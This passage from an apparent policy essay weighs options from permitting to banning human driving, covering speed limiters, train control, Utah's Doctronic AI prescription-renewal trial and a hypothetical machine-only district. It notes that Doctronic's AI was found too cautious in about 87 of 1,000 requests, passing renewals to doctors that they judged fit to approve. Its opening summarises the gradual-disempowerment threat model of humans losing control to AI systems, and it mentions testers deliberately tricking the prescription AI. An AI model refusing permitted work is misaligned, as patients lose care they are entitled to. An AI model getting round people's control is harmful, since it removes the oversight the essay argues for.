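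*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the most ambitious argument of this kind, that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines gradually take over all these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Anyone who refuses to use the machines will fall behind competitors who use them.

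By the same argument, votes and property might not be enough protection. A government that got its revenue from machines and used them to enforce its orders would have less to fear from ignoring an election. The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the government, which could then weaken the rules that protected everyone else.

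Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he doubted this would happen if engineers could make each AI system do what its user intended with little effort or expense. People could then ask their own systems to warn them that they were losing influence and help them keep it. He was more worried about small groups using AI to seize power. His reply is persuasive if everyone has access to capable systems and acts on the warnings in time. It is less persuasive if people see the problem but would fall behind their rivals if they stopped alone, and stopping alone wouldn't solve it.

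Banning human driving would probably contribute only a little to a loss of this kind, since few people influence their government by driving. People who drive for a living are an exception. In September 2000, British lorry drivers and farmers blockaded fuel depots to protest against fuel taxes. Petrol stations ran dry within days, and the government made concessions on the taxes that November. If lorries were automated, there would be no lorry drivers to join such a blockade. Many people would be glad of that, because a few thousand protesters had disrupted everyone else's lives. But the government would also have one less reason to listen to drivers if it could move food and fuel without them.

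## Choosing between permission, incentive, mandate and ban

A legislature that wants fewer road deaths has many options short of forbidding people to drive. It can charge drivers for the danger they cause, require equipment that corrects their errors, or close only some roads to them. The table lists the measures by how much choice they remove, starting with the least.

| Measure | What a driver may still do | What supporters must show | What would defeat it |
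|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Drive as before | The machine doesn't put other people in more danger | A group that the machine endangers more than human drivers do |
| Insurance pricing | Drive, at a price | The price matches the harm that driving causes | Premiums well above that harm |
| Assistance with override | Drive, and overrule the machine | Crashes fall among drivers who have the equipment | Most drivers switch it off, or pay less attention because of it |
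| Assistance without override | Drive, except in ways the machine prevents | The machine is nearly always right when it steps in | False alarms that cause crashes, or frequent good reasons to disobey |
| Machine-only roads | Drive elsewhere | Removing human drivers prevents many more injuries than sharing the road | Danger that moves to nearby streets, or people who can't get home |
| General ban | Drive on private land | Machines are safer than good drivers on nearly every road, at a price nearly everyone can pay | A milder measure that brings most of the benefit |

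A common mistake is to use evidence for a measure near the top of the table, such as permission, to support one near the bottom, such as a ban. Waymo's record is strong evidence for permitting its cars in the cities where they drive, but anyone who wants to ban human drivers from those streets has to show how many more injuries a ban would prevent than permission alone.

The order in the table won't be right for everyone. A nurse who can't afford a tripled insurance premium loses more from the premium than from a rule that keeps her car out of the city centre.

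### Charging drivers for the danger

The law can permit a dangerous choice and hold people liable for the result. Germany has no general speed limit on its motorways, but a driver can be liable if excessive speed was a major factor in a crash, as *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* points out. A legislature could likewise permit human driving and, as Abbott proposes, make drivers pay for crashes that a machine would have avoided.

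The price needs to match the harm. If the state charges more than that to push people into switching, it should justify the extra charge as it would a ban on low-income drivers.

### Equipment that drivers can overrule

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit with a camera, a digital map or both. The EU adopted the law in 2019 and applied it to new models from July 2022. Carmakers can choose whether the system responds to speeding with a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic slowing. The driver can override the system by pressing harder on the pedal, or switch it off until the next time she starts the car.

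Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated in 2005 that fatal crashes in Britain would fall by 37% if no car could exceed the speed limit, and by about 18% if cars only advised drivers of it. These forecasts are old, but they show how to judge whether drivers should be able to override a speed limiter. Someone who wants to remove the override can claim only about 19 percentage points of the reduction, because advice alone would bring the rest. We have to weigh that gain against the limiter's mistakes. If a car's camera on a motorway picks up a 30 mph sign from a side road, the mistake would only annoy a driver who can override the limiter, but without an override a lorry might run into the back of her car.

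Automatic emergency braking leaves the driver much less time to object. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised American regulators to make a basic version standard on nearly all new cars by 2022. IIHS found that such systems roughly halve the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead. Systems that also detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night.

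In April 2024 NHTSA made a stricter version of automatic braking compulsory. As issued, the rule requires new cars and light trucks from September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. In January 2025 the carmakers' main trade association asked a federal court to overturn it. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The lives saved would be only about 1% of American road deaths, partly because most new cars already had some form of automatic braking and NHTSA rightly counted only the rule's additional effect.

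Both kinds of equipment work while a person is driving, so their record is not evidence that a person can take over when a machine that is driving fails. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that cars that hand the harder decisions to a person bring back the handover problem.

### A train that stops against its driver's wishes

American railways have gone further. In September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, was sending text messages when he passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people, including himself. The next month Congress required positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous chemicals. An onboard computer compares the train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead, and calculates the train's stopping distance. It warns the driver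 first, and if he doesn't slow down, it applies the brakes and he can't override it.

Safety investigators had been asking for a system like positive train control since about 1970. They counted more than 150 accidents that it could have prevented, with more than 300 deaths. Congress set a deadline of 2015 and later extended it, in some cases to the end of 2020, when the system was running on all the roughly 57,500 miles of route that needed it. In December 2017, during the extension, a passenger train near DuPont, Washington, took a 30 mph curve at 78 mph and derailed on a line where the system wasn't yet working, killing three people.

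The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that positive train control, which can stop trains automatically, would cost up to $13 billion over 20 years and bring less than $700 million in safety benefits. On those figures, the aggregate welfare argument falls far short of justifying the system, even though it is almost always right to stop the train. A defender could say that passengers can't protect themselves from a careless driver and are entitled to more safety than a cost-benefit analysis would support. The analysis could come out very differently for cars, since they kill far more people.

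Train control is also easier to justify than its cost suggests, because it takes so little away from the driver. He still drives the train, but he can't pass a red signal or take a curve much too fast, which he rarely has a good reason to do. Virginia took a similar approach to dangerous motorists in 2025, when it passed a law that lets courts order some reckless drivers to use a speed limiter instead of suspending their licences. Careful drivers are unaffected, and drivers ordered to use a limiter can still drive to work.

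### Places where people may still drive

Müller and Gogoll propose banning human driving only in "regular traffic". The moral case against human driving is much weaker on a track where everyone has come to drive.

In *Driving in the Networked Age*, the investor Reid Hoffman would prohibit human driving in many contexts but still allow it on racetracks, in larger areas resembling golf courses or game reserves, and on public roads in extremely remote places. The remote roads matter more than the racetracks, because a ban that exempted only racetracks could leave a farmer with no way to get home.

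Seidman and Gaon recommend a milder approach for the transition. In 2020, they expected human drivers and automated cars to share the roads for the next five to ten years, and wanted governments to begin with flexible guidelines before passing detailed laws. They advise against special lanes for private automated cars, and oppose an outright ban on human driving unless keeping lanes for human drivers is physically, technologically or economically impossible.

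That condition is very strict. Keeping a lane for human drivers might be possible and still lead to hundreds of avoidable deaths, and Seidman and Gaon don't say how many would be too many. Separate lanes also wouldn't preserve what they value most. They like the public road because millionaires and paupers have to share it, but human drivers kept to their own lane would mostly meet one another.

They acknowledge a weakness in their advice on guidelines. If governments regulate only as problems come up, companies such as Google and Tesla may set practices that are hard to change later. Guidelines therefore work better if the legislature says early which decisions it will keep for itself, such as whether carmakers may sell the data from people's journeys.

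### Leaving the change to buyers

Pearl (2020), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, thinks a ban will probably be unnecessary. She orders responses to a new technology from those that rely most on law to those that rely least: product bans, limits on where and when people may use it, lawsuits, prices, convenience and consumer taste. She thinks the last three matter more than the law.

Pearl's main evidence is the disappearance of the horse. American cities changed from carriages to cars in about ten years, although she finds no place that banned horses from public roads outright in the early decades of the twentieth century. Cities that did ban horse-drawn carriages did so when hardly anyone objected, and the bans affected only the few people who still drove them. She expects human driving to end in much the same way, as people see their neighbours relaxing in the back seat.

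Pearl also shows that legislatures can time restrictions badly. New York City cracked down on electric bicycles in late 2017, then lifted the restrictions about six months later after protests on behalf of the immigrants who used them to deliver meals. Chicago waited too long to deal with dangerously crowded streetcars, which killed 132 people in the first eleven months of 1906. Pearl fears that banning human driving too early would provoke a furious reaction, and that an early law on automated cars might not fit the cars companies build. The District of Columbia, for example, required a driver ready to take control, which would have excluded a car with no steering wheel.

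This is good advice about timing, but the history of the horse also shows that consumer choice can fail to protect people who aren't the buyers. Children used to play in the street. By 1918, cars were a leading cause of death for children in some areas, and parents responded by keeping them indoors or teaching them to look both ways. Pearl says this worked better than regulation, but the children lost the street because of cars other people had bought. If people on foot have a claim to be safe from human drivers, a legislature can't just wait for the drivers to want something else.

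Pearl also suggests that governments can steer buyers without regulating the product, by removing parking spaces or raising licence fees and tolls. She sees it as an advantage that such measures avoid much of the politics of lawmaking, but that is a reason to be suspicious of them. A council that removes parking spaces to get rid of human drivers has made a decision about human driving, and it owes drivers the same explanation it would owe them for a ban.

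People can lose the choice to drive even without any pressure from government. If carmakers stop fitting steering wheels because most buyers don't want them, a woman who still wants one can only buy a car without one. This doesn't mean that somebody must make her a car with a steering wheel, any more than somebody must make carriages. But her purchase isn't evidence that she agreed to give up driving, and the German ethics commission's objection to compulsory use covers people left with no practical alternative.

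### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

Utah is testing how to remove the human check on prescription renewals in stages. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the aim is to help patients who have trouble finding or paying for a doctor. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene.

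The system can only renew a doctor's existing prescription, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't change a dose, and the trial excludes controlled drugs and injections. Patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, so for them the trial is a form of permission. The state proposes to remove the doctor's check before the renewal reaches the pharmacist.

In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal beforehand. In the second, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a system ordinarily cannot move to the second phase until it reaches a set rate of agreement with the doctors. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to move on. It now needs 250 for each group of drugs, and the state must also approve. This is a clear improvement, because a good record with blood-pressure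 pills is little evidence of how the system will do with antidepressants.

But 250 renewals are too few to rule out rare, dangerous mistakes. If the AI makes such a mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that 250 renewals will contain none. A perfect record in 250 cases shows only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.2%. That may be enough for a drug that does little harm if a patient takes it for an extra month, but it isn't enough for one that can cause a fatal heart rhythm. Utah has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list.

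Much therefore depends on the checks in the second phase, and accounts of them differ. Healthesystems describes doctors reviewing every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. If 10 of 1,000 renewals were dangerous, doctors reviewing all of them could catch all ten, but a 10% sample would contain one dangerous renewal on average, and none about a third of the time.

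Doctors' agreement with the AI over the first five months looks good at first sight. In every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in about 720, and the first doctor agreed with about 655 of those. A second doctor reviewed the other 65 or so and approved all but about 22. The AI passed the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in about 87.

These figures have several weaknesses. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A doctor who agrees with a renewal may also be wrong. Doctronic's best-known figure, which it gave to regulators, is that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. This is even weaker evidence for the trial because, as Becker's Hospital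 Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports, these were urgent-care cases, not renewals.

After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. It also acknowledged, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet and that outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. So there was some evidence that the AI was safe while doctors checked everything, but hardly any that patients were better off. After seven months the trial was still in its first phase, which suggests the state was serious about not advancing it on a fixed schedule.

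One of Doctronic's founders says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found it too cautious. That might help patients, but the system that then works alone would not be the one the doctors tested. The state should make the company restart the count of 250 after any such change.

The arrangements for liability are fairly strong. The company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and patients keep every right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the trial at any time and for any reason. But every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. In the second phase, she may never have seen the renewal, and she could become the most obvious person to blame for a mistake she had no chance to catch. She deserves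 the kind of immunity Britain gives the user of a self-driving car, unless she wrote the rules that the AI followed badly.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the trial was a controlled test and that doctors were still reviewing every refill. The department has since set up a working group with the board. Consulting the board first would have taken little effort, and its doctors might have spotted the two drugs that the state later removed.

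The trial's first term ends in October 2026, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions. The state also expects companies to publish which phase they have reached and when they moved on, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. A legislature could copy these rules for cars, but it would have to define the stages by place and speed because it couldn't rely on checks after the event. A doctor who finds a bad prescription renewal the next day can often phone the patient before it does any harm, but a crash can't be undone.

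### A city closes some streets to human drivers

Suppose a city with the necessary legal powers wants to allow only automated cars in its central district. If people did all the driving there, there would be 100 injury crashes a year. The automated cars are five times safer, and even without the rule, they would make up half the traffic by its start date.

Without the rule, the district would have 60 crashes a year, 50 from human drivers and 10 from machines. With it, there would be 20. The rule prevents 40 crashes a year, although a supporter who compared it with the old, all-human district would claim 80. Some drivers will drive around the district to avoid the rule. If they cause 10 more crashes in the surrounding streets, the rule prevents only 30 overall.

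The council should compare the proposed rule with milder and stricter measures. If, as Carsten and Tate estimate, speed limiters without an override prevent 20% of injury crashes, fitting them to the remaining human-driven cars would prevent 10 crashes a year. Closing the district to all private cars might prevent more crashes than the proposed rule, under which automated cars would still have 20. If the council wants to keep allowing automated cars, it has to explain why their journeys are worth those crashes.

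**Poorer residents and older cars.** Suppose 500 households in the district depend on old cars and can't afford new ones. Each makes 600 trips a year, and a robotaxi costs $5 more per trip than the household's own car. Paying the difference would cost the city $1.5 million a year. Or the city could let these households keep driving. If they make up 5% of the traffic, they would have 5 crashes a year where machines would have 1, so the exemption would add 4 crashes a year.

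The city would then be paying about $375,000 for each crash that the subsidy avoided. American crashes in 2019 caused about $300,000 of harm per person injured, including deaths and damage to cars, so the two options are close on cost alone. The exemption also lets a plumber bring his van home with his tools in it. It could end when a household replaces its car, so the number of exempt cars would fall without anyone having to scrap one. With the exemption, the rule prevents 26 crashes a year.

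In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. In a machine-only district, a failure like that could leave people with no way to get home by car. The ban on human driving should lapse automatically when, say, half the automated cars have been out of service for 30 minutes, and ambulances and fire engines should keep human drivers at all times. The city could also require at least two companies with different software, so that a single bad update can't stop every car.

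Letting people drive in an emergency helps only if they still know how. When train control fails, railways can keep trains moving under special restrictions because the drivers drive every day. One machine-only district does little damage to driving skill, since its residents will still drive elsewhere. But if the city keeps adding districts, its emergency plan will come to depend on people who haven't driven for years. The city could ask residents each year whether they have driven in the past month, and stop adding districts if too few have. It could also pay bus drivers to keep in practice as a reserve.

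Three years is a reasonable term before the council reviews the rule, because crashes vary by chance. A district that expects 60 in a year could easily have anywhere from 45 to 75. A fall of 26 would probably show up within a year, but if the true fall were only 10, the city would need more than two years to have even a 50% chance of detecting it. The council should also keep a similar district open to both kinds of car. Crashes will fall everywhere as more people switch, and without that comparison the council would credit the rule with the whole decline.

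Before the rule starts, the council should publish the results that would end it, such as a reduction of fewer than 10 crashes a year, more injuries among pedestrians, or a serious outage that left people unable to get home. The rule should expire after three years unless the council votes to renew it, leaving people free to drive in the district again. Anyone who wants to keep them from driving there will then have to make the case from the district's own record.
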